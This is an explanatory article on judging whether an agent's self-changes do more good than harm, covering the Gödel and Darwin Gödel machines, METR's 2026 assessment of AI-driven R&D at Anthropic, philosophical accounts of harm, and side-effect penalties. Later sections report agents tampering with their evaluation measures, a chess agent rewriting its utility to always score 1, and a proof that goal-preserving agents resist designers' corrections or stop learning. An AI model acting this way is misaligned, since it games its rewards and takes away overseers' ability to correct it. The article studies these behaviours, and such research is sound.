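# Measuring whether an agent's self-improvement does more good than harm over time

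## Self-improvement and the question of net benefit

An agent engages in self-improvement when it changes itself to perform better or become better by some standard. People do this by training, studying or taking medicine, and some AI systems do it by rewriting parts of their own software. Such changes often bring losses as well as gains, and the losses may come much later or fall on someone else. To find out whether a change does more good than harm, an evaluator has to decide what counts as good and harm, choose what to compare the changed agent with, and track the effects for as long as they last.

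### Terms and cases

An agent is anything that chooses actions to achieve an aim, such as a person or a program that answers customers' complaints. A change is a lasting alteration an agent makes to itself, such as to its skills, memory, tools, code or values. Six months of training changes a runner in this sense, but a sprint for a bus does not. Benefit is whatever the change makes better for everyone it affects, and harm is whatever it makes worse, judged by the values the evaluator chooses. The net impact of a change is its benefit minus its harm, relative to a baseline, for as long as its effects last. The baseline is the course of events that the evaluator compares with the changed agent's.

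Suppose the runner increases her weekly distance by a third. Her times improve for two months, but the extra load also wears on her bones, and in the fifth month a stress fracture ends her season. A coach who checks her times in week eight sees only the benefit. Even in hindsight, it is hard to tell whether the change did more good than harm, because that depends on how she values two fast months against losing the rest of the season, and on whether she would have been injured anyway on her old plan.

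An AI agent built around a language model has several parts that can change separately. The weights are the numbers, set in training, that hold what the model has learned. Memory is the notes the agent keeps from one task to the next. Tools are programs it can call, such as a code search, and instructions are the text that tells the model how to behave. The workflow is the order of steps, such as writing three solutions and keeping the best. New weights are expensive to produce and hard to inspect, whereas anyone can read a new line of instructions and delete it. Deleting the line does not undo what the agent did while it was in place.

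In an invented example, a company's support agent handles 1,000 customer cases a month and resolves 700 of them. It then changes its own instructions so that it offers a quick refund whenever a customer complains. From the first month after the change, it resolves 760 cases a month, a gain of 60. From month 7, customers who have noticed the change start to exploit it with false complaints, which harms the company as much as losing 90 resolved cases a month would. Both the gain and the harm continue until month 24, when the effects of the change end.

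### The Gödel machine: no change without a proof

An acceptance rule is the condition a change must meet to be kept. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) proposed an extremely strict one for a program that can rewrite any part of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. The program must first prove that a rewrite is useful. It is named after the logician Kurt Gödel, whose 1931 formulas refer to themselves, as the machine's proofs refer to the machine.

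The machine lives for *T* time steps. At each step it may receive a reward *r*, a number that can also be negative, as when a robot bumps into an obstacle. Its aim at any time *t* is to make the expected sum of all rewards still to come as large as possible:

$$u(s, Env) = E_{\mu}\left[\sum_{\tau=t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right]$$

Here *s* is the machine's own state, including its program, and *Env* is the state of its surroundings. *E* with the subscript μ is the average over possible futures, weighted by their probabilities under the distribution μ. The machine's information about μ may be limited to a set of distributions that contains it. Rewards in the last step count as much as rewards now. Schmidhuber allows other goals, such as maximizing the worst case instead of the average.

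The initial software has two parts. One interacts with the environment, perhaps rather badly. The other searches for proofs, starting from axioms that describe the hardware, the initial program, the rewards, the resources that computing uses and whatever the designer knows about the environment. The search pairs each candidate rewriting program, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*, with a proof about it. Any instruction that lengthens a proof must add an axiom, apply a rule of inference or record a fact that the machine can verify for itself, so a proof can contain a false step only if an axiom is false. The search continues until a proof ends in Schmidhuber's "target theorem", which is that running this *switchprog* now gives a higher *u* than leaving the software as it is. The machine then runs that *switchprog*.

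The second option, leaving the software as it is, still allows later changes, because the unaltered program keeps searching and may find a better rewrite. The value of waiting therefore includes the value of every rewrite that the present program might still find, less the time spent looking. A rewrite that improves on today's program but would prevent a much better one later fails the test. This is why Schmidhuber can call an accepted rewrite globally optimal, though only relative to the axioms, the available resources and the initial search method.

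The rule is a test of net impact. The baseline is the machine that carries on searching, the horizon (the length of time over which effects count) is the rest of its life, and a single sum of rewards covers both benefit and harm. To prove anything about the support agent's refund habit, the machine would need axioms that imply how customers behave in month 7. If the axioms leave that behaviour open, the machine may find no proof and so keep its old instructions, whether or not the habit is useful. If an axiom wrongly states that customers never respond to refund policy, the machine could prove that a harmful habit is useful. The guarantee therefore depends on how accurately the designer has described the world and the reward. A rewrite that alters the agent's own utility function raises a further problem.

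Schmidhuber concedes two limits. By Gödel's theorem, any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable, so even a machine with unlimited computing power must pass over some real improvements. A machine with limited time and memory must also pass over those whose proofs are too long for it. He responds that humans cannot do much either when no proof of a rewrite's usefulness exists. This seems hasty, because people often adopt changes based on a trial and drop them if the trial goes badly.

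### The Darwin Gödel Machine: tests in place of proofs

Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Darwin Gödel Machine* that nobody can in practice prove that a modification to an AI system will help without making restrictive assumptions about the system. Their example is a coding agent that gets a new tool for running tests. The tool seems useful, but if it is tuned to one set-up, it may confuse an agent that works in another, and its effect also depends on the model's training and the task. Because nobody has axioms from which to derive that effect, the system tries the change and measures the result.

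The system starts with a single coding agent, a program built around a language model with fixed weights. The agent has one tool for running commands and one for editing files. In each round, the system picks a parent from an archive of earlier agents, favouring those with high scores and few offspring. The parent reads the logs of its own test runs, proposes a feature that might have helped, and adds it to its own code. The system then scores the resulting agent on a coding benchmark, starting with ten tasks and adding more if the agent looks promising. This process can change the agent's tools, prompts and workflow. Zhang and colleagues left retraining the weights to future work, and the agents could not alter the archive or how parents were chosen.

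A new agent enters the archive if its code compiles and it can still edit a codebase, even if it performs worse than its parent. Weaker versions stay available, with a smaller chance of selection, because they may lead to stronger ones. This condition is much looser than Schmidhuber's, and it suits a laboratory, where a bad version wastes some computing time. A company with one support agent serving real customers is less able to tolerate weaker versions.

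Over 80 rounds, the best score rose from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks that people had checked for solvability, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The full system did better than a version in which the original agent made all the modifications and a version that always built on the latest agent. These results came from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o3-mini, which their developers have long since replaced, but they still matter because they show that the loop of self-modification and testing worked at all.

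The move from proof to test also narrowed what the system measured. Benefit became the share of benchmark tasks solved. Harm counted only if it lowered that share or broke the agent's ability to edit code, and the horizon shrank to the length of a test run. If the support agent had used such a test with 1,000 stored cases, it would have resolved 760 instead of 700 and kept the refund habit, because customers in stored cases can't learn to exploit it. Zhang and colleagues openly state their most important assumption, that a higher coding score means a better coder and hence a better self-modifier. Later work casts doubt on this assumption in two ways. The Huxley-Gödel Machine rates an agent by its descendants' results, and agents that can edit their own code have sometimes tampered with the measure.

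### What METR measured at Anthropic in 2026

By late 2026 outside evaluators were studying self-improvement at the scale of a company. Anthropic uses its Claude models to help build their successors, and it let METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that evaluates AI systems, examine how much this speeds up the work. METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the assessment took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people a little over eleven weeks. METR held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use. It took no payment, though Anthropic supplied free use of its models.

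*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes METR's main conclusions in full (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement). On clearly specified tasks, Anthropic's models are probably gaining ability about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. METR is highly uncertain about this and would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3 times. The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores. It has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

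METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the current acceleration. It guesses that the use of AI accounts for about 80% of it, Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but calls that number very uncertain. In informal polls, Anthropic's employees put their own speed-up as high as twelvefold. METR treated those answers as very weak evidence, because people gave them with little thought and one person's faster work does not speed up a whole company by the same amount. Staff also told METR that AI mostly assists researchers and seldom contributes on its own, so the self-improving agent here is the company together with its models.

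These figures measure how fast a score rises, not net impact. Faster progress brings the benefits of AI forward, but it also hastens dangerous capabilities and job losses, so a score can rise twice as fast while the balance of good and harm moves either way. METR assessed one part of the harm separately. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the project, goes further in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, judging that Anthropic has already crossed a related threshold for "dramatic" acceleration. That threshold also measures pace, since it is met when capabilities progress at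 twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI is a plausible cause.

The most obvious complaint about the study is that outsiders cannot check it. Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information, and METR states that the company redacted more than half of the evidence METR had found most informative. Much of that evidence was ambiguous even to those who saw it. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, conceded the difficulty but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might help others go faster. Outside access still revealed new information. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic publicly described the speed-up in August as "not yet by a factor of 2", while METR calculated a figure of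 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of the same report.

The acceleration may also be limited to work that a program or a language model can grade, and may not extend to messier work. METR itself gives this warning, according to Chan and Huamani in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid CEO's call to slowdown*. Naam supports the general point in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* with data from inside OpenAI and Google, where AI copes with much shorter tasks than benchmark trends would predict. He uses little or no data from Anthropic, so his argument casts more doubt on benchmark trends as a measure than on this particular estimate.

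*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redrew METR's graph and found that the points fit quite well with a one-off jump at Mythos, a larger family of Anthropic models, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier slope. That would be a smaller acceleration. A deeper objection appeared after the report in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a long-running thread on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI's models went through a similar doubling of pace in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to explain it. That doubling came around the arrival of reasoning models, which developers train by reinforcement to work through a problem before answering. Anthropic's models showed no such break then, and their doubling in late 2025 may be the same step a year later. METR allows that causes other than AI probably played a large role in late 2025, so the objection, which the public data cannot settle, bears mainly on METR's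 80% guess.

The headline estimate also depends on the choice of baseline. Bot Mutiny reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analyses, and is 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are, or because Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do. In the second case, part of the measured acceleration is an error in the baseline.

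## What the changed agent should be compared with

The choice of baseline matters as much for a single change as it did for METR's estimate of a whole company's progress. Much recent philosophical work on harm starts from the counterfactual comparative account, on which an event harms someone if it leaves her worse off than she would otherwise have been, and benefits her if it leaves her better off. Hanna (2015), in *Harm*, states the test in terms of possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. An event is harmful overall for a person if she is better off in the closest possible world without it than she is as a result of it. The test is for overall harm because an event can have mixed effects. Training that takes up the runner's free evenings harms her in one respect but may still benefit her on the whole.

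Net impact extends this comparison to everyone the change affects. If *W* with the subscript *i* stands for how well things go for individual *i* while the effects last, then

$$\text{net impact} = \sum_i \left( W_i^{\text{change}} - W_i^{\text{baseline}} \right)$$

The evaluator must decide whose benefits and harms to include in the sum, where benefits are positive terms and harms are negative. The support agent's refund habit affects its users, who are the customers and the company. It also affects third parties, such as rival firms that start to receive false complaints from people who learned the trick from the agent. If the effects last for decades, the sum should include future people too. It should include the agent itself only if things can go well or badly for the agent. This is obviously true of the runner, but much less obvious for a program.

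### Three baselines for one change

In a variant of the example, the changed agent resolves 760 cases a month, up from 700. In the same month, the company rewrites a confusing page on its website, which would have helped the old agent resolve 740. The agent could instead have started asking each customer one question before answering, and would then have resolved 780.

| Baseline | Cases resolved | Difference | Question it answers |
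|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's past self | 700 | +60 | Is the agent doing better than before? |
| What would have happened anyway | 740 | +20 | What difference did the change make? |
| The best available alternative | 780 | −20 | Did the agent choose the best option? |

The agent's past self is the easiest baseline to use because the company already has the figure on record. But this comparison credits the agent with the 40 cases that the new web page would have resolved anyway. It can also hide a benefit. If an ageing runner keeps her times steady by training harder, she shows no gain over her past self, although she would have slowed down without the training. *What it means for an event to harm* defends a past-state baseline as part of a causal account, in which the event must also cause the worse state. An evaluator using that account would at least have to ask what effect the web page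 had.

The counterfactual comparative account requires the figure of 740, which also fits the idea of an impact, but nobody observes that figure. METR met this difficulty when it compared Anthropic's pace with the company's own past and had to guess how much of the rise was due to AI.

The best available alternative depends on how many options the evaluator lists, and a longer list can make the change look worse but never better. A shortfall of 20 cases against that alternative also doesn't mean that the change did harm. If every missed opportunity to help were a harm, people would be harming strangers by not giving them their savings. The comparison is useful mainly beforehand, when the agent must choose one of several candidate changes.

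Norcross, in *Morality by Degrees*, holds that an act can be worse for someone than one alternative and better than another, but that no further fact settles whether it harms her. Eggleston, in *Some Acts Really Harm*, defends the standard account against him. *The Question-Centered Account of Harm and Benefit* takes a middle position, holding that situations raise particular questions about a person's interests and that only some alternatives are relevant to them. Norcross's comparisons seem to be enough for choosing between changes to an agent, since the options are known, but a company deciding whether it owes its customers compensation needs to settle on one baseline.

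### Pre-emption

Bradley's *Doing Away with Harm* (2012) presses a well-known objection to the counterfactual account. Batman dies of a heart attack, and a millisecond later a cannonball hits his body. The cannonball would have killed him anyway, so the account implies that the heart attack did him no harm. Philosophers call this pre-emption, because one cause acts before another that would have done the same damage.

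Feit's *Plural Harm* (2015) replies that the two events harm Batman together. On his principle, several events jointly harm a person if they are the smallest group of events without which she would have been better off. This is useful for evaluating an agent that changes itself often. Suppose the support agent writes the refund habit into its instructions and later into its memory. Deleting either entry alone leaves the habit in place, so an evaluator who tests each deletion separately will conclude that both entries are harmless, and will find the harm only by deleting them together.

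Feit's principle works less well when the second event never happens. In a case Hanna discusses, a furious coach chokes a philosopher, and only his anger-management training stops him from tearing the man's arms off instead. Feit suggests that the choking and the coach's rage together harm the philosopher. But if the coach would have done nothing without the rage, then the rage alone is the smallest group, and the choking is no longer part of the harm. Hanna compares the choking with the closest world in which the coach does not act on his intention to hurt the philosopher. This comparison gives the right answer here, but only because the worse attack would have come from the same intention.

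Klocksiem (2012), in *A Defense of the Counterfactual Comparative Account of Harm*, argues that what "otherwise" means depends on context. Breaking someone's legs seems harmful if we imagine that everyone would otherwise have left her alone, and less so if we imagine that a killer would otherwise have found her uninjured. This reply works less well for the coach's case, because what he would have done instead is part of the story, and he could still have left the philosopher alone.

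Pre-emption is less of a problem for measuring net impact than it seems. Suppose the software's supplier was about to install the refund habit anyway. The agent's decision to adopt it then made almost no difference, so a figure close to zero is correct for an evaluator who wants to know whether blocking that decision would have helped. The same figure would mislead someone who wants to know why the company is losing money.

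### Failure to benefit

Bradley's other main objection is that the account seems to treat merely failing to benefit someone as harming them. For example, Batman buys a set of golf clubs for Robin, then decides to keep them. Robin would have been happier with the clubs, so the account seems to imply that Batman harmed him.

Feit and Hanna answer that most failures to benefit are not events, so the account does not apply to them. If Batman does make a decision, and Robin would have had the clubs without it, they think calling that decision harmful is defensible. Klocksiem later proposed separating the claim that there is a harm from the claim that an agent does harm. Carlson, Johansson and Risberg (2023) raise three sets of problems for that proposal in *Doing Harm*.

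The support agent's 20 missed cases count the same whether they are called a harm or a lost benefit, unless the evaluator gives harm more weight than benefit. The baseline then determines which losses get the extra weight, so a company could make a damaging change look better by choosing a low baseline and calling the damage a smaller benefit.

### People who would not otherwise exist

Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who decides to have a child while so young that she gives it a bad start in life. If she had waited, she would have had a different child and given that one a better start. Her actual child has a life worth living and would otherwise never have existed, so her decision has not made it worse off. This is the non-identity problem. Self-improvement can raise it too, for instance when a woman retrains for a new career and has her children later.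 The baseline term in the formula for net impact has no obvious value for someone who does not exist in the baseline.

Parfit suggested comparing outcomes instead of individuals. If the same number of people will live either way, the outcome is worse when those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. With this change, the measure works as long as the numbers match. When they differ, the evaluator also needs a rule for the value of an extra life, and philosophers have not agreed on one.

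Others define harm without this comparison. Harman holds that causing someone pain, disease, disability or death harms them, whatever would have happened otherwise, so the girl's child can be a victim of harm. In Shiffrin's best-known case, a rich man drops gold from a plane as a gift, and one piece breaks a stranger's arm. Shiffrin counts the broken arm as a harm even though the gold leaves the stranger better off overall. Hanser defines harm as an event in which someone loses a basic good, such as health, or is prevented from gaining it.

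In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) object to Harman's account that a thief who takes half of someone's lottery winnings harms that person, even though having half a jackpot is not a bad state. Harman offered only a sufficient condition, so this shows at most that her account is incomplete. They also object that Hanser's account cannot attribute a loss to a particular cause, such as a doctor or a disease, and an evaluator of a change needs that attribution. These rival accounts also don't produce differences that can be added up, so they cannot replace the baseline. An evaluator can still use them as a list of harms to check for, because a positive total may hide some of them.

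Bradley concluded that harm is a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that philosophers should replace it with better-behaved notions. Feit defends keeping the concept but giving it a smaller role in ethics. *Feit on the normative importance of harm* (2023) judges that defence unsuccessful. A measure of net impact can largely do without the concept of harm, because it needs only differences in how well people fare. Lawmakers cannot easily drop the concept. In *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022) counted over 25 uses of "harm" or "harmful" in the proposal for Europe's AI Act, and concluded that automated systems need a formal definition of harm.

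### Formal definitions of counterfactual harm

Richens and his co-authors begin by comparing two treatments for a disease that kills half of those who go untreated. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the rest, half of whom recover anyway. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20%. Under both, 80% of patients survive, but only treatment 2 kills people who would have lived without it.

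To capture the difference, Richens and colleagues compare each patient's outcome with what would have happened under a default action, written *ā*. For discrete outcomes, the harm of action *a* in circumstances *x* with outcome *y* is

$$h(a,x,y)=\sum_{y^*}P(Y_{\bar a}=y^*\mid a,x,y)\,\max\{0,\;U(\bar a,x,y^*)-U(a,x,y)\}$$

*U* is the person's utility, which measures how good an outcome is for her. *P* is the probability that the default would have led to outcome *y\**, given everything that did happen. The "max" keeps only the cases in which the default would have been better. Benefit has the same formula with the two utilities swapped. If survival counts as 1, death counts as 0 and the default is no treatment, treatment 1 has an expected benefit of 0.3 and no expected harm. Treatment 2 has an expected benefit of 0.4 and an expected harm of 0.1. Richens and colleagues prove that expected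 benefit minus expected harm always equals the action's expected utility minus the default's. This difference is 0.3 for both treatments.

The support agent's gain of 20 cases could likewise mean 20 newly resolved and none lost, or 120 newly resolved and 100 lost, and the company can't tell which from monthly totals. Doctors can't observe the same patient both treated and untreated, so they need a causal model of how the treatment works to calculate how many patients it helped and harmed. A company can at least run the old and new versions of its agent on the same stored case.

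The separation can matter a great deal. In a model of the antipsychotic drug aripiprazole, fitted to trial data, a dose below the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the effect by only 2%. Richens and colleagues also prove that, for any score that depends only on the circumstances, the action and its outcome, there is some shift in conditions after which maximizing the score can lead to needless harm, meaning that another action would have been at least as good for the person and less harmful. The proof assumes that the person cares enough about outcomes. The coding scores that guided the Darwin Gödel Machine are of this type. The proof does not show how often such shifts occur.

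Someone still has to choose the default. Richens and colleagues treat that choice as part of the question, much as a drug trial has to specify a control treatment. They handle pre-emption by counting only some causal paths. If Alice robs Bob moments before Eve would have done so, the evaluator can leave out Alice's effect on Eve and find that Alice harmed Bob. But they admit that the same causal model fits a case in which Alice shoots Bob to spare him death by torture, and in that case most people want to include her effect on the torturer.

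Beckers and colleagues use a default level of utility instead of a default action. On their definition, an action harms someone if it meets two conditions:

- the outcome is worse for her than the default level;
- the action, rather than some alternative, caused this outcome rather than a better one.

An event *strictly* harms someone if, in addition to meeting the conditions for harm, the alternative would not have turned out worse for them. The paper's test for causes allows the evaluator to hold some facts fixed. The cannonball did not kill Batman, because he had already died of a heart attack. If the evaluator holds fixed that the cannonball did not kill him and removes the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death. In the golf club example, whether Robin is harmed depends on the default. He has no claim to a set, so Batman does not harm him by keeping the clubs, but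 he might if Robin were his caddy and received new clubs every season.

In their main example, a self-driving car swerves into a safety fence to avoid a much worse crash, injuring its owner, Bob. With utilities of 1 for no injury, 0.5 for the fence and 0 for the crash, and no injury as the default, the car harms Bob but does not strictly harm him. Bob replies that the car could have alerted him and that he would have steered clear. If the model includes that option and he is right about his driving, the car strictly harmed him. The definition doesn't settle the dispute, but it shows that the disagreement is about which alternatives to include. *Quantifying Harm* (2022) extends the approach to amounts of harm.

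Beckers and colleagues offer a counterexample to Richens and colleagues' definition of harm. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug to which the patient has a rare and terrible reaction. Under that definition, the doctor did no harm if following the guidelines is the default action. Richens and colleagues answer that "no treatment" is the natural default in that case, and they give a counterexample to the rival definition. An officer does not swim out to a drowning soldier, and an enemy sharpshooter then kills the soldier. A second sharpshooter would have killed him if the officer had tried. The rival definition holds fixed that the second sharpshooter did not fire, so it implies that the officer harmed the soldier, even though the soldier would have died either way. For net impact, Richens and colleagues' approach is more convenient because its benefits and harms add up to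 the total difference.

### Baselines for an agent that acts step by step

The definitions so far judge one action at a time, whereas a self-improving agent may make hundreds of changes. Research on side effects has studied this problem in programs that learn from rewards. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward at each step:

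$$r(s_t,a_t)-\beta\, d(s_{t+1};s'_{t+1})$$

Here *r* is the reward for the task, *s* is the actual state of the world, *s′* is the baseline state, *d* measures how far *s* is from *s′*, and β sets the size of the penalty. They tried three baselines in small grid worlds.

With the *starting-state* baseline, the agent compares the world with how it was at the start. In one grid world, a conveyor belt carries sushi to a hungry customer. Once he eats it, the starting state can't be restored, so two of the three distance measures led the agent to take the sushi off the belt. The third, which measures only whether the agent can still return to the baseline state, avoided this only because the agent could never return whatever it did, so the penalty was always at its maximum.

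The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing from the start. With this baseline, the agent leaves the sushi alone. In another grid world, it earns a reward for saving a vase that would otherwise fall off the belt and break. The vase breaks in the baseline, so an intact vase counts as a deviation. Under most versions of the penalty, the agent collects its reward and then puts the vase back on the belt, which Krakovna and her co-authors call offsetting.

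The *stepwise inaction* baseline is what would have happened if the agent had taken all its earlier actions but done nothing at the latest step. The agent is then penalized only once for saving the vase, so it has no reason to undo its work. But this baseline doesn't capture delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole when the two outcomes are compared. By the time it breaks, the earlier action is part of the baseline, so the vase is broken there too.

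An evaluator who compares each version of the support agent only with the version before it will make the same mistake. The refund habit looks good in month 1. When the false complaints begin in month 7, the previous version also has the habit, so later comparisons don't show the damage it causes. Krakovna and colleagues deal with the vase by running two simulations, one from the state after the action and one from the state without it, with the agent doing nothing further in either. They compare the two at every later step. With this correction, the stepwise baseline avoided both interference and offsetting in their tests. The method relied on a perfect simulator of a tiny world, which a company dealing with real customers does not have.

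Doing nothing can also be a poor standard. Krakovna and colleagues point out that for a car on a winding road, doing nothing at any moment means a crash, so an agent driving it would get no penalty for spilling coffee inside. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) notes more generally that inaction is not always safe, and that offsetting is sometimes desirable. For example, an agent that opens a gate to get through should close it again. For the support agent, doing nothing means keeping the old instructions while the company and its customers carry on as usual. If those instructions rely on a program that the company is about to switch off, the old agent would soon resolve hardly any cases, and almost any change would look like an improvement.

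## Judging a change that alters the agent's own values

The formulas for net impact and counterfactual harm score both the changed agent's course and the baseline with the same measure of how well things go. If a change alters what the agent values, that measure could be based on its old values or its new ones, and the two may rank the courses in opposite orders.

Suppose a coach offers the runner a place in a squad whose members live and train together. She now cares most about her family and friends. She knows that athletes who join usually come to care most about racing, and she expects to change in the same way. The invented scores below assume that one scale can measure how good each life is by either set of values.

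| | Staying | Joining |
|---|---|---|
| By her old values | 10 | 6 |
| By her new values | 2 | 9 |

She should stay according to her old values but join according to her new ones. Learning more about the squad won't settle the matter, because the scores are already based on her knowing what each life would be like.

### Two selves and no neutral judge

In a well-known case from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian in the nineteenth century will inherit large estates in several years. Because of his socialist ideals, he plans to give the land to the peasants. He fears that his ideals will fade, so he signs a document that gives the land away and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should regard the man who asks as only his "corrupted later self". In middle age he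 does ask, and she refuses. Pettigrew (2018), in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, gives a modern version. Fernando can bind himself now to give a tenth of his pension to charity, but he knows that once he retires he will want his children to have the money.

Parfit thinks the wife is right. On his view, psychological ties such as memory and character connect a person to his earlier self, and these ties can weaken over the years. The middle-aged man is so weakly connected to the young one that he counts as someone else, so he can't release her from the promise she made to the young man. Beck (1989), in *Parfit and the Russians*, replies that the same reasoning counts against the young man. If his later self is someone else, the young man has signed away another person's land, and nobody can bind another person by a promise. The wife has changed over twenty years too, so she may no longer be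 bound either. Beck adds that the husband has kept many of his memories and traits, which should give him at least some right to release her. Parfit (1973), in *Later selves and moral principles*, had himself argued that weaker connections make past commitments less binding.

The claim that the later man is "not me" may also depend on the values in dispute. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* describes studies in which people treated morality and personality as most central to the self, and saw unwelcome changes as more drastic than welcome ones. So if a young socialist regards the landowner as a different person, his judgment may reflect his socialism as much as any fact about identity.

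The philosopher L. A. Paul calls an experience transformative if people can learn what it is like only by having it and it changes their core preferences. In *Becoming a Vampire*, the first chapter of her book on the subject, Paul (2014) imagines a chance to become a vampire. All your friends have done it, and they say they would never go back. Paul thinks relying on their word alone would be suspect, because they now have the preferences of vampires. Her real-life examples include having a first child and, for someone born deaf, getting an implant that makes hearing possible.

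Many of Paul's critics reply that people can know enough in advance. Harman argues that caring for a much younger sibling gives some evidence of what parenthood is like. Dougherty, Horowitz and Sliwa imagine a box that everyone enjoys looking into, though nobody can describe the experience. It seems rational to look. But these replies deal only with ignorance. If looking into the box also gave people a passion for boxes, their enthusiasm would be weaker evidence for someone who doesn't yet have that passion.

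Paul's advice is to choose according to whether you want to discover who you will become. *Choosing to be changed* objects that this leaves out moral reasons and a person's practical identity, roughly the commitments that make her who she is. The advice also doesn't help much with measuring net impact, because a person's curiosity about her future self gives an evaluator no way to score the years that follow.

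### Judging by present values

The Gödel machine accepts only rewrites that it can prove useful. It may rewrite its own utility function, but Schmidhuber allows this only if the new function is provably better according to the old one. This rule still permits some changes of values. A runner who cares only about winning might win more races if she came to enjoy training for its own sake, so she could accept that change. Joining the squad would fail the test because it scores only 6 by her old values, while staying scores 10.

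Omohundro argued in 2008 that any sufficiently intelligent system will try to preserve its goals, since a future self with the same goals is more likely to achieve them. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, turned this argument into mathematics and found that it holds only for agents that calculate value in a particular way. In their model, an agent can replace its policy (the rule by which it chooses actions) or its utility function at every step. The utility function gives each history of actions and observations a score from 0 to 1. An agent that Everitt and his co-authors call realistic values an action at time *t* as

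$$Q_t = E\left[\sum_{k=t}^{\infty}\gamma^{\,k-t}\,u_t(h_k)\right]$$

Here *h*ₖ is the history up to step *k*, γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and *u*ₜ is the agent's current utility function. *E* is again the average over possible futures, given that each later version of the agent will follow its own policy. The other two types of agent differ in how they score or predict the future.

| Agent | Scores the future by | Expects later actions to follow | Proved result |
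|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The utility function it will have at each later step | Its current policy | It is optimal to adopt a utility function that always gives 1 |
| Ignorant | Its current utility function | Its current policy | Which self-modification it makes has no effect on the value it calculates |
| Realistic | Its current utility function | The policies of its later versions | Each later version acts as well, by the original utility function, as the first would have |

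In the paper's example, an agent plays chess by typing moves and gets rewards for legal moves and wins. It discovers a bug that lets it type a command setting its utility function to 1 whatever happens. The hedonistic agent types the command because every later step then gets the highest possible score, and from then on it has no reason to play well. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep choosing moves as it does now, so it sees no harm in typing the command and may do so by accident. The realistic agent predicts that its successor would play badly. Its current utility function gives lost games a low score, so it doesn't type the command.

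The proof for the realistic agent works by induction. Suppose the current version acts optimally by the original utility function. Choosing a successor is one of its actions, and a successor that would act worse after some possible observation would lower the expected score. The current version therefore picks a successor that also acts optimally, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choice. The proof still allows harmless changes, such as faster code that behaves the same way.

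Everitt and colleagues point out that the theorem assumes the agent knows what each modification will do, and that it covers only the situations the agent reaches. They add that it does not rule out the chess agent tampering with the chess program to get rewards for games it hasn't won. They also call the good performance of realistic agents "nearly tautological", since they measure performance by the original utility function.

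The theorem therefore applies to bad values as well as good ones. If the designers made a mistake in the original utility function, a realistic agent will resist their attempts to correct it. An agent whose utility function is supposed to change as it learns what people want will prefer to modify itself so that it stops learning. Schmidhuber notes that in some environments, a machine could earn the most reward by repeating one pleasurable action forever. It might then delete most of its own software, including the part that searches for proofs, which would be an improvement by its present values.

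People can get stuck in the same way. A prejudiced man who judges by his present values will count an education that cures his prejudice as a loss. One reply is that present values often include a wish for different ones. Pettigrew describes Giang, who values seriousness in everything but would like to care a little more about fun, as his friend Gail does. If spending more time with Gail would change him in this way, his present values count in favour of the change.

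Another reply is that learning differs from changing values. An agent whose fixed aim is to do what its users want can change its mind about what they want without giving up that aim. In Everitt's example, the agent has a reason to stop learning only because learning would replace its utility function. Both replies depend on starting values that allow correction, and the prejudiced man may not want to be corrected.

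### Judging by the new values

Joining scores 9 by the runner's new values, and not joining scores 2. The best argument for this standard is that her new self will have to live with the result, perhaps for forty years. It seems odd to judge those years by what she cared about for a few weeks before she joined.

One of Pettigrew's cases shows the problem with judging a change by the values it produces. Deborah has a virus. If she becomes pregnant now, her child will very probably develop an aggressive cancer at around the age of forty. If she waits three months, there is no risk. Waiting seems clearly better now, but if she doesn't wait, she will probably love the child she has so much that she prefers it to any other she might have had. By the values she will then hold, she was right not to wait. Paul and Sunstein raised the same problem in 2019 for nudges, which are ways of presenting options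 that steer people's choices. Someone may approve of a nudge afterwards only because it has changed her values. Pettigrew has since looked for a better test of when a nudge is legitimate.

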